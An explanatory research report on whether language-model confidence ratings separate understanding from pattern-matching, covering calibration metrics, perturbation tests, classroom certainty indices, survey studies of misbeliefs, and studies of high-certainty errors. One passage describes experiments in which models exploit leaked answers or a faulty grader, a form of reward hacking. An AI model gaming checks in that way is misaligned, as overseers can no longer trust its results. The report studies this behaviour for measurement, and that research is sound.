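# Using confidence ratings to tell understanding from pattern-matching in language model answers

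## What confidence ratings would have to show

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by producing a likely continuation. Some of its correct answers rest on knowledge that would also solve a changed version of the question, while others rest on the question's similarity to training text, so the model can fail as soon as the details change. The two kinds of correct answer look identical. Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, though, and its confidence rating would be useful if it helped to tell them apart.

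In February 2026 a puzzle spread on social media. Someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and has to choose between walking and driving. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model can answer "drive" for two reasons. It may register that the car must come along, or it may have learned that driving is the safe reply to walk-or-drive questions. If only the errand changes, so that the person wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the right answer becomes "walk", and a model that says "drive" by default gets it wrong.

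Strong models do this too. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which one small edit removes a hidden constraint and reverses the right choice. They had people check the pairs, then ran ten models on both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in essentially every trial where the constraint applied. When the constraint was removed, it still chose as if it applied in 18% of trials, and in 19 of the 100 scenarios its usual choice was the same in both versions. It would have received full marks for those 19 on a benchmark containing only the versions with the constraint. Across the ten models, the error rate with the constraint removed ranged from 12% to 39%, compared with 10% for human raters. The human rate is biased low because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios to keep.

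### Two routes and the range between them

This report defines understanding by behaviour, which avoids the old argument over whether a machine can really understand anything. Understanding, or knowledge application, means answering from knowledge that still works when the surface details of a question change. Surface pattern-matching means answering from resemblance to training text, so that success depends on wording, format or familiar details. The route is which of these two processes produced an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. A perturbation is a controlled change to a question that should leave the required knowledge the same. The gift-card version is a perturbation because it requires the same understanding of where the car needs to be, even though the answer flips.

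In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) build a formal test on a similar basis, and count a question's natural rephrasings as part of what must be understood. Teachers needed the distinction long before chatbots existed, and the paper quotes the education writers Wiggins and McTighe, who separate understanding from the ability to "know the right answer when prompted".

Application and matching are the ends of a range, and a single answer can contain some of each. Li and colleagues took seven models with downloadable weights, varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and tracked how strongly each model preferred walking. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance, although distance should make no difference when the car has to be there. It faded along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody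 needs a car, and the constraint only shifted that curve towards driving. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, reliably answered "drive" at 100 metres because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop ten metres away, so a modest shift was enough. The constraint affected that model's answer but did not settle it, as it would have if the model had reasoned that the car must be at the car wash.

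Whole models show the same mixture. A model memorises when it stores training text, or near copies of it, so that it can reproduce the text. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reviews work in which pockets of memorisation exist alongside broad generalisation in one system, although theorists had earlier expected each to crowd out the other. Experiments still have to simplify by sorting answers into two categories, and some answers will fit neither well.

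Recall is not a fault when a question only requires a stored fact, such as the capital of Australia. One can still test whether the model gives the same fact when the question is rephrased. If it completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" but names Sydney when asked where the federal government sits, it has stored little more than a string of words. Getting both right shows that it has the knowledge in the behavioural sense, even though it derived nothing.

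### Five measures of confidence

Stated confidence is a number or category that the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave their models a scale from 0 to 100, explained its two ends, and asked "what confidence score do you have in your answer?" *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and tells it to choose, without reasoning or explanation, one of ten classes from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The format of the question affects the ratings. When Pawitan and Holmes asked for fair betting odds instead, GPT-4o offered even odds 55% of the time and Mistral Large 2 only 2%, apparently because the models interpreted the word "odds" differently.

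An evaluator can use token probability without asking the model how confident it is. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Given the prompt "Should I walk or drive? Reply with one word", the evaluator reads off the probability of "drive". For a longer answer, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers then score low just because they are long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the common correction, which is to take the root that matches the number of tokens (here the cube root, 0.71).

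A token probability applies to one wording of a claim, and the same claim can be worded in several ways. If "drive" and "take the car" are equally likely replies, each gets only part of the probability, however sure the model is about the car. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a token score therefore need not be the probability that the answer is correct. A model's stated confidence doesn't directly reveal that probability either. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as a separate signal with its own behaviour.

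To measure P(True), the evaluator shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks something like "Is the proposed answer true or false?", and reads the probability of "true" rather than the text of the reply. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use a similar measure, P(pass), based on asking whether the answer would pass a checker. They divide the probability of "pass" by the combined probability of "pass" and "not pass", which excludes probability assigned to irrelevant tokens. Calculated the same way, probabilities of 0.6 for "true" and 0.2 for "false" would give a P(True) of 0.75.

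Agreement is the share of repeated answers to the same question that coincide. The evaluator sends an identical prompt ("Should I walk or drive? Reply with one word") several times, with the temperature, the setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of tokens, above zero. Suppose seven runs give four "drive" and three "walk". The most common answer has a share of 4/7, or 0.57. One can also count pairs: of the 21 possible pairs of answers, 6 match on "drive" and 3 on "walk", which makes 9/21, or 0.43. A third summary, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing and then measures the spread over groups:

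semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in the group) × ln(share of answers in the group)

It is zero when every answer falls into one group, and 0.68 for the four-three split.

Paraphrase consistency is whether the answer stays the same when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, made seven versions of each maths problem. One instruction to the rewriting model was to "Rewrite the problem stem using substantially different synonymous wording", with every answer option left alone. Others reordered the premises, changed the notation, turned the problem into an outline or a dialogue, laid out the options as a table, or translated everything into Chinese. The score is the share of matching pairs:

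paraphrase consistency = (pairs of versions with the same answer) / (all pairs of versions)

On one problem about complex numbers, the model Qwen3-8B answered the original correctly with option E. In seven replies to reworded versions, it chose E twice and A three times, and the researchers' software could not read an answer in the other two. The two E's form one matching pair and the three A's form three, so 4 of the 21 possible pairs match, a consistency of 0.19. Bao and colleagues count unreadable replies as matching nothing, so that missing answers cannot inflate the score. Among the five readable answers alone, 4 of 10 pairs match. A low score can therefore reflect trouble with formatting as well as trouble with the problem.

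Agreement and paraphrase consistency are limited as ways to find out how a model reached its answer. A model that says "drive" by default will say it seven times out of seven, and will keep saying it when the question is rephrased, because every paraphrase still offers the choice between walking and driving. Rewording can show that an answer depends on particular words, but detecting dependence on a cue that survives rewording takes an edit like the gift card, after which the cue no longer leads to the right answer.

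### Scoring confidence against correctness

A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together and doesn't show which ones are mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

The three usual scores are easiest to see on a small made-up set of ten answers.

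| Rating | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of similarly rated answers, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − mean confidence in the group|

The upper group has a gap of 0.9 − 0.833 = 0.067 and a weight of 0.6; the lower group has a gap of 0.1 and a weight of 0.4. Each contributes 0.04, so ECE is 0.08. Real ratings take many values, so the evaluator has to choose the groups, and the result depends on that choice.

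The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Five answers miss by 0.1 and add 0.05 in total. The confident mistake misses by 0.9 and adds 0.81. The two correct answers at 0.6 add 0.32, and the two wrong ones add 0.72. The sum is 1.90, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.19. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

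AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name from radar work) is about ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(correct answer rated higher) + ½ P(tie)

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the measure as how often you would win a bet that, given one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher confidence. For example, seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. In ten pairs, the correct answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, so you win the bet. Nine pairs are ties, five at 0.9 and four at 0.6, and each counts as half a win. In the last two, the wrong answer has the higher confidence, so you lose. The score is (10 + 4.5)/21, or 0.69, where 0.5 would be no better than a coin flip.

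These scores can disagree. If the model rates all ten answers 0.7, ECE drops to zero, since seven of the ten are correct, but the Brier score worsens to 0.21 and AUROC falls to 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC next to ECE for this reason. If the model instead inflates its original ratings, so that 0.9 becomes 0.99 and 0.6 becomes 0.95, their order is unchanged and AUROC stays at 0.69, but ECE more than triples to 0.27. Flat ratings do occur in practice, as Pawitan and Holmes found when two of the 2024 models they tested rated every answer 100 on a logic task. Newer models would need separate tests, which would still measure only how the ratings relate to correctness.

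### Correctness and route

All three scores use only the confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. They don't take into account how the model reached the answer, so a model could score perfectly on all three while matching every answer from memory. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a related distinction between when one should believe an output and why. They assign the "why" to a different kind of method, which traces an output back to the training examples that influenced it.

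Language models give correct answers without the matching knowledge often enough to worry about. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fits two scientists, except for a last detail that rules one of them out. One item describes a celebrated theoretical physicist who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. In separate conversations, they asked whether each man had received the prize. DeepSeek V3.2, with extended reasoning off, got both facts right for only 62% of the questions it had answered correctly. For nearly all the rest, it gave the same reply about both candidates, which provides no basis for choosing between them. Some of those correct answers must be luck, since a coin flip picks the right scientist half the time. A grader who marks them correct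 is still crediting the model with knowledge it could not produce when asked directly.

A confidence rating may distinguish understanding from pattern-matching less well than a reworded question does. Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers, 50 by applying what it understands and 50 by pattern-matching. It reports high confidence in 90% of the applied answers and 80% of the matched ones. When an evaluator rewords each question, the model still answers correctly for 90% of the applied answers, but for only 40% of the matched ones.

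| Evidence | Applied | Matched | Share applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| Low rating | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Passes the rewording | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Fails the rewording | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The chance that a given answer came from application starts at 50%. A high rating alone raises it to 45/85, or 53%, while passing the rewording test alone raises it to 45/65, or 69%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the rates for applied and matched answers, not on how high those rates are. For the rating, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125, which is very weak evidence; for the rewording test, it is 2.25. Raising the chance from 50% to 90% would require a ratio of 9, such as from a test that 90% of applied answers pass and only 10% of matched ones do.

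The rating in this example may still be excellent at detecting correct answers. If we add 100 wrong answers, 20% of which the model rates as high, the rating has an AUROC of 0.83 for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC for telling understanding from pattern-matching among the correct answers is only 0.55. If a paper reported only the first figure, readers could not infer the second.

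Better calibration would not obviously help confidence ratings distinguish understanding from pattern-matching. A model that has memorised a well-known question and its answer is very likely to be right about that question, so it should give a high rating. If understanding and pattern-matching are equally reliable on the original wording, a rating that tracks the chance of being right should be the same for both. Ratings can reflect the difference only indirectly, on questions where pattern-matching fails more often than understanding. The difference that matters appears later, when the question is changed, but the model was asked to rate only its answer to the original.

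### What a sound test needs

To test whether confidence ratings can tell understanding from pattern-matching, a researcher first has to determine which of the two produced each answer without using confidence. Otherwise the argument is circular, because a researcher who labels hesitant answers "pattern-matching" will then find that confidence predicts the label.

One such marker is whether an answer stays right when a hint is removed. Zhang and colleagues added a hint to hard maths and code problems, giving an answer and attributing it to a Stanford professor, and then removed it. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. In other set-ups, they trained the model on problems whose index number gave away the answer, or with a faulty grader that also accepted, say, any number divisible by 5. They then measured confidence at successive points in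 the model's written reasoning and tested how well high early confidence identified shortcuts. Across six combinations of task and set-up, AUROC ranged from 0.33 to 0.76 for stated confidence, from 0.14 to 0.57 for P(pass), and from 0.62 to 0.94 for agreement among sampled answers. Values far below 0.5 mean that the shortcuts had lower early confidence than the other answers. Stated confidence was therefore higher for shortcuts in one setting and lower in another, which makes it useless to anyone who doesn't already know which setting they are in.

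Another marker of pattern-matching is whether the model can recite the question. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, with extended reasoning switched off, on 30 popular riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. The models got 84.9% of the originals right and 50.7% of the altered versions. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model could do this, it was more likely to be right on the original and less likely to be right on the altered version. This is good evidence of matching, and the test doesn't involve asking the model about its confidence.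 Failure to recite a riddle is weaker evidence against matching, because the model may still have stored the punchline.

The comparison also has to hold correctness equal. Suppose that applied answers are right 90% of the time and matched ones 50%, and that the model gives a high rating to 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, whatever the route. Among correct answers, the rating then carries no information about the route. But if right and wrong answers are pooled, a high rating still raises the chance that an answer was applied from 50% to 60%, because applied answers are more often correct. The pooled results would then seem to show that confidence detects understanding when it only detects correctness.

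Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated early confidence from correctness in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They cut a model's written reasoning at eleven points, asked for an immediate answer at each, and recorded how often it matched the final one. Some models had in effect settled on the answer before the reasoning began. Among correct answers to a test of commonsense questions, a second model found flaws in 12.5% of the reasoning that settled early and 3.7% of the reasoning that built up gradually, so early confidence is related to something beyond correctness. However, a flaw in the written reasoning is a less precise marker than a removed hint. On a set of multi-step puzzles, the second model found at least one flaw in the reasoning behind 67% of the correct answers, and it is hard to believe that all of those came from surface matching.

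Difficulty is the easiest confounder to overlook because it can still affect the results when only correct answers are compared. Bao and colleagues measured it as the share of other models that get a problem wrong. Among problems the model itself had solved, they found that inconsistency under rewording still rose with difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match in order), as did semantic entropy (0.44). A correct answer may therefore be shaky because the question was hard, even if the model took no shortcut. Removing the hint has the same weakness. Any problem that the model fails without the hint is by definition hard for it, so part of the difference between the shortcuts and the rest may come from difficulty rather than from how the model reached the answer.

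*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of this effect. A model answers two questions ten times each. On the easy question, it is right nine times and its confidence is always 1. On the hard question, it is right once and its confidence is always 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, because the confidence never varies there. The ratings separate the easy question from the hard one but can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

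The same can happen with routes, and the cleanest guard is to compare applied and matched answers to the same question. Failing that, the researcher can match questions on difficulty, but then has to choose between difficulty for models and difficulty for humans. Models train on much of the same text, so a question that many of them have memorised will look easy by their error rates, and adjusting for those rates may remove part of the effect under study. Human ratings avoid this problem but measure something different. On the two sets of maths problems that Bao and colleagues used, the human and model difficulty rankings correlated at only 0.35 and 0.54.

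## Sorting answers by correctness and certainty

The simplest way to learn more from a confidence rating is to combine it with whether the answer was correct, which sorts answers into a grid of four boxes. Physics teachers have used such a grid since the 1990s to distinguish students who have learned something false from students who have learned nothing. Language model researchers have since built their own grid for factual errors. Both grids depend on what we can infer about a person or model from a confident answer, which is less clear than it seems, even for people.

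### Certainty ratings in the classroom

Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) introduced the Certainty of Response Index to find misconceptions with an ordinary multiple-choice test. The student rates their certainty in each answer from 0 to 5.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Totally guessed |
| 1 | Almost a guess |
| 2 | Not sure |
| 3 | Sure |
| 4 | Almost certain |
| 5 | Certain |

The cut-off is 2.5, so ratings of 0, 1 and 2 count as low certainty and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 as high. A right answer indicates knowledge if certainty is high and a lucky guess if it is low. A wrong answer indicates a misconception if certainty is high and a lack of knowledge if it is low. Teachers care about which kind of wrong answer a student gives because the remedies differ. A student who has never encountered an idea needs to learn it, while a student with a misconception first has to give up a false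 belief.

The North American Association for Environmental Education (NAAEE), in *New Diagnostic Test Measures Misconceptions*, gives the example of someone who answers that depletion of the ozone layer causes global warming. That person may believe it or may simply have guessed wrong. Suppose a test asks for the main cause of global warming and offers four options, including greenhouse gases and the hole in the ozone layer. Four students might answer like this:

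| Answer | Rating | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 5 | Knowledge |
| Greenhouse gases | 1 | Lucky guess |
| Ozone layer | 4 | Misconception |
| Ozone layer | 0 | Lack of knowledge |

Without the ratings, the teacher would see two right answers and two wrong ones.

The boxes are less precise than their names suggest. If 100 students who gave low ratings on this question were guessing blindly among four options, about 25 would be right. If 45 are right, some of them must have known something, so the "lucky guess" box also includes students who half-remembered the lesson or underrated their knowledge. Koevoets-Beach and colleagues, in *Measures of Confidence*, cite evidence from Dunning and Kruger that the least skilled people in a subject are the most likely to be unaware of their lack of skill. A student who knows nothing about the atmosphere may therefore rate a guess 4 and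 end up in the misconception box.

The knowledge box matters most for telling understanding from pattern-matching, because the index has no separate box for confident right answers learned by rote. A student who has memorised "greenhouse gases" as the answer to this question and a student who can explain how those gases trap heat will both write 5. Asking both why Venus is hotter than Mercury, although Mercury is closer to the sun, might separate them, since probably only the second student will have an answer.

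### Whether people stand by answers they were certain of

The misconception reading assumes that a wrong answer given with certainty expresses a firm belief. If it does, the person should give the same answer some weeks later, with about the same certainty. Political scientists relied on the same assumption when they used certainty ratings to separate misinformed voters from uninformed ones. Graham (2022) tested this assumption in *Measuring Misperceptions?* and found that even people who reported being 100% certain of a falsehood often backed away from it later.

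In five surveys, Graham asked the same people the same questions twice, between a week and a year apart. More than 5,600 people completed both rounds. People in the first survey had to say which of four things the US federal government spends least on: foreign aid, Medicare, national defence or Social Security. Only 28% correctly chose foreign aid. Those who were wrong were almost as certain as those who were right, averaging 2.83 against 2.92 on a five-point scale. One to three weeks later, 65% of those who had been right gave the same answer, compared with 49% of those who had been wrong.

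Graham's *Abridged appendix to Measuring Misperceptions?* (2022) breaks these figures down by certainty. The table gives the share of people who repeated their first answer.

| First answer | Lowest certainty | Highest certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 51% | 80% |
| Wrong | 46% | 43% |

Certainty was a good predictor of whether people would repeat a right answer, but it did not predict whether they would repeat a wrong one. The low-certainty column is also evidence against lucky guessing. People who choose at random among four options repeat their answer 25% of the time, and these people did so about twice as often, so most of them must have leaned toward one answer.

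The later surveys used questions with two options and a certainty scale from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. This let Graham measure stability more finely, as the probability that a person later gives to their original answer. Suppose someone is 100% certain that world temperatures have not risen over the past century. If they give the same answer in the second survey with 80% certainty, they score 0.80. If they switch to saying that temperatures have risen, with 75% certainty, they score 0.25. Firm believers would average close to 1, and blind guessers 0.5.

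The last two surveys covered science and COVID-19. These are some of the false statements that people chose with 100% certainty, with the average probability they gave to the same statement in the second round:

| False statement | People | Later probability |
|---|---|---|
| World temperatures have not risen | 34 | 0.54 |
| The continents have not moved | 32 | 0.58 |
| Electrons are larger than atoms | 96 | 0.72 |
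| Most evidence shows that childhood vaccines cause autism | 46 | 0.78 |
| Lasers work by focusing sound waves | 61 | 0.79 |
| The Trump administration cut funding for the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) before the pandemic | 118 | 0.86 |

Across all the politically contested questions in these surveys, the average was 0.77 for people who had been certain and wrong and 0.93 for those who had been certain and right. The belief that lasers use sound is not politically contested, but people who were certain of it held on to it about as well as those who were certain that vaccines cause autism.

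Graham describes most of these answers as "miseducated" guesses, meaning conclusions that people reach on the spot from misleading considerations. One Republican was 87% certain that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that releasing it would have settled the question of where he was born. A year later, the same person was 75% certain that Obama had released it. The first answer felt well founded because the person had thought of a decent argument for it, but different considerations came to mind the second time.

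People might also have learned the truth between surveys, which would make wrong answers look less stable than they were. To check, Graham added bets to two of the surveys. On each question, people chose between winning a prize if their answer was correct and a fixed chance of winning the same prize. Someone who would rather bet on their answer than take an 8 in 10 chance, but would rather take a 9 in 10 chance than bet on their answer, must put the probability that they are right between 0.8 and 0.9. In one survey, people placed their bets in the same sitting as they gave their ratings, so they had no time to learn the truth in between. On that survey's questions of basic political knowledge, people who had claimed 100% certainty bet as if their probability of being right were 0.95 when they were right and 0.81 when they were wrong. This gap is smaller than in most of the repeated surveys,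 but people had still lost some of their certainty within minutes.

The most striking result, on global temperature, may come from accidental clicks. Graham instead concludes that blind guessing accounts for nearly all denials that the world has warmed. Of the 920 people who claimed complete certainty on this question, 886 chose the right statement and 34 the wrong one. If 2% of the people who were certain of warming clicked the wrong statement by accident, about 18 of the 34 wrong answers would be slips. Those 18 people would return to the right answer in the second survey, and even if the other 16 were firm deniers who never wavered, the average would still be near 0.5. In the survey that checked whether people were paying attention, certain wrong answers on contested questions were much more stable among those who passed both checks (0.81) than among those who failed at least one (0.58),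 as one would expect if some of the wrong answers were slips.

An average of 0.77 leaves the same doubt about the other questions. Everyone in the group could be moderately convinced, or half could be immovable and the other half close to guessing. Graham's results therefore show that identifying a misconception takes a second measurement, not just a high rating beside a wrong answer. They do not show that misconceptions are rare. This depends a lot on the question. On the CDC funding item, the people who were certain and right later gave their answer a probability of only 0.62, well below the 0.86 for those who were certain and wrong.

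Some of the instability comes from how people use the scale. Graham had half the participants in the last two surveys work through four short stories about someone answering a question on petrol prices, with feedback on how certain that person should be. The exercise took about a minute and raised the correlation between people's false beliefs in the two rounds from 0.15 to 0.21, which is still low. Physics students' false beliefs might be more stable than survey respondents', since everyday experience with pushing and throwing things gives them lasting reasons for wrong ideas about force, but checking this would require testing the same students twice.

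### Errors despite knowledge

Researchers can find out whether a language model had the right answer available when it gave a wrong one, which a teacher can rarely do with a student. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) based their grid in *HACK* on this distinction. They used factual questions from two large collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and three models with downloadable weights: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

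The researchers test the model's knowledge by asking it each question six times, after three sample questions with answers. The model produces one answer by always taking the most probable next token and five more with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.5). If all six answers match the reference answer, the researchers count the knowledge as present. If none do, they count it as absent. They set aside the remaining 3% to 5% of questions, where only some answers matched. Mistral got all six answers right for 65% of the questions in TriviaQA and 31% of those in Natural Questions.

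The researchers then took the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and asked them again with a different opening and only one sample question. Some openings were plain requests for help with a tricky question. Others were instructions to be accurate, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." One was a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. The models now got 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions and 7% to 14% of the Natural Questions wrong, depending on the model and the opening. For example, Llama had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

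Adding certainty gives four categories of error:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge present | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Knowledge absent | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The grid looks like the one for students, but the boxes mean different things. Hasan and colleagues sort answers by both certainty and correctness, whereas every answer in this table is wrong. A student's misconception, meaning a falsehood learned as fact, would fall under "uninformed guess", as would a plausible invention. Certainty misalignment has no counterpart in the classroom index, because it requires evidence that the same student can also answer the question correctly. The Republican who changed his mind about the birth certificate is a closer match for it than a student with a fixed wrong idea.

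"Knowledge" is also too strong a word for what the test measures. Six matching answers show that one particular prompt reliably leads the model to the right words. Simhi and colleagues regard the Arctic fox answer as a failure to retrieve something the model knows. But understanding in the behavioural sense has to survive changes in surface details, including the opening of a prompt. By that standard, if the answer changes from polar bear to Arctic fox when someone asks for accuracy, the polar bear answer was partly pattern-matching all along. The data fit both descriptions, so the test shows that the model can produce the right answer but not that it understands the fact.

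### Checking the labels by steering

A label such as "knowledge present" needs some support beyond the test that produced it. Simhi and colleagues looked for that support inside the models, with a technique known as activation steering. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a researcher can change them while the model is running. The team recorded the activations at the last token of the answer for many wrong answers and many right ones, averaged each set, and took the difference as a direction that leads from wrong to right. They then added a multiple of this difference while the model answered new questions:

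new activation = old activation + 5 × (average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

They did this in the 48 attention heads whose activations best separated right answers from wrong ones. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. The added numbers contain no information about Greenland or any other particular question, so if steering turns "Arctic fox" into "polar bear", the model must already have stored the link to polar bears. Steering should help little when the model lacks the knowledge.

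The results mostly support this. In the paper's summary figures, steering corrected up to 22% of errors made despite knowledge and less than 8% of errors made without it. In the detailed results, across models, question sets and openings, it corrected 7% to 23% of errors made despite knowledge and 2% to 7% of those made without it. The gap was narrowest for Gemma on Natural Questions with the Alice and Bob opening, at 7% and 5%. Steering also spoiled some correct answers, though never more than 7%.

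This is decent evidence that the two groups of errors differ on average, but it can't confirm the label on a single answer. Even in the best case, more than three quarters of the errors made despite knowledge stayed wrong. A few of the errors supposedly made without knowledge did turn into right answers, and Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that some of those may be facts the model had stored but never produced in six attempts. Because they calculated a separate steering direction for each group, part of the gap may come from one direction steering more effectively than the other. And if the right answer was a close second for the questions that the model usually gets right, any mild steering might restore it. That would count as knowledge under the six-answer test, but it wouldn't show whether the model can use the fact in a changed question.

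### How many of the errors are certain

To sort the errors by certainty, Simhi and colleagues used three measures, none of which involves asking the model how sure it is. The first is the probability of the answer's first token, skipping filler such as "The answer is". The second is the gap between that probability and the runner-up's. The third is semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers agree in meaning. The first two depend only on the first token, so they can be high even when the model is undecided between George Washington and George Bush, since both names start with "George".

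Each measure needs a cut-off between certain and uncertain, which the researchers chose from the data. They took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and found the cut-off that produced the fewest misfits, meaning wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Suppose there are ten of each. If a cut-off of 0.5 leaves two wrong answers above it and three right ones below, there are five misfits. If a cut-off of 0.7 leaves one wrong answer above it and six right ones below, there are seven, so the researchers would choose 0.5. Using equal numbers gives a higher cut-off than the natural mix of answers would, because right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones for questions the model knows. A higher cut-off leaves fewer errors in the certain group.

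Of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, between 9% and 43% were still above the certainty threshold. In a rough calculation for Mistral on Natural Questions, the model has the knowledge to answer about 3,100 out of 10,000 questions. With realistic openings, it gets about 9% of those wrong, or 285. By the token-probability measure, 40% of these errors are certain, which is about 110 errors, or roughly 1% of all the questions. The 9% to 43% does not cover confident errors on the roughly 6,400 questions for which the model never produced the right answer.

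The share of confident errors also depends on the measure of certainty. For Mistral on the same question set, it was 40% by token probability and 20% by semantic entropy.

Some errors will fall above any threshold as long as right and wrong answers overlap in certainty, so the 9% to 43% might be the tail of a distribution and not a distinct kind of error. To address this objection, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors under different openings. They divided the number of questions that did so under both of two openings by the number that did so under at least one. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, this overlap was 41% for Mistral and 26% for Llama, compared with 14% and 5% for random samples of the same number of errors. High-certainty errors therefore recur more often than chance would predict. Some may recur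 because the reference answer is too strict or the question is ambiguous, although the researchers removed synonyms and near matches and found only one correct answer among 40 supposed errors they checked by hand.

As Graham found in people, high certainty in a model does not mean that a wrong answer will persist. In people, certainty goes with persistence to some degree: on the contested science and COVID-19 questions, the later probability for wrong answers rose from 0.46 at the lowest certainty to 0.77 at the highest. Among the models, even Mistral's overlap of 41% means that most questions that produced a high-certainty error under one of two openings did not do so under both.

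*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, found much the same with two openings, the Alice and Bob story and a child asking for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the errors despite knowledge were above the cut-off. The study also compared the basic Mistral model with the version trained to follow instructions, which is the kind people talk to. With the school-project opening, about 20% of the basic model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-following version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A fixed cut-off like the 2.5 on the classroom scale would therefore sort the two versions' errors quite differently.

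High-certainty errors are a practical problem because a common defence against false answers is to withhold an answer when certainty is low. In *HACK*, methods of this kind did well on errors in general but, almost by definition, much worse on high-certainty ones. The performance of a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations dropped far less, so the activations contained some sign of the error even when the answer's probability did not. Training the classifier on a larger share of high-certainty errors improved results on these errors by 1% to 5% over existing methods.

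### What carries over from people to models

Researchers could fill in the classroom grid for a language model by asking it to rate its answers from 0 to 5, as students do, but *HACK* uses token probability, which is not a self-report. Its four categories show that a model can produce a wrong answer with high probability when the right one was available, but not that the model would report being sure. We can't tell from these results, for example, whether Llama would have rated "Arctic fox" a 5.

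Graham's remedy of asking again is easier to apply to a model than to a person. A student remembers the first test, and a survey respondent may look up the answer before the second. A model has no memory of the first conversation when it starts a new one, so a researcher can repeat the question immediately and in any number of forms. Changing the opening of the prompt is a better test than repeating the same prompt, because repeated sampling from one prompt mostly measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers.

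Class averages are harder to apply to language models. Teachers look for misconceptions that many students share, such as the one about the ozone layer, and can plan a lesson around them. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on facts that both knew, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Even for a single model, different openings produced different errors, with overlaps of 0.29 to 0.47. A list of one model's confident mistakes is therefore of little use for another, and the procedure has to be repeated for every new model.

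The exact rates may not carry over to newer systems either. The three models in the main experiments date from 2024 and have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Simhi and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters, and its errors were as certain as those of the smaller version, or slightly more so. This is evidence against the idea that the problem disappears with size, but one comparison within a single family of models is weak evidence about today's leading systems. Short trivia questions are also a narrow test. They suit a study of stored facts because a program can check the answers, but most of them test recall and give a model little chance to apply knowledge to a new case.

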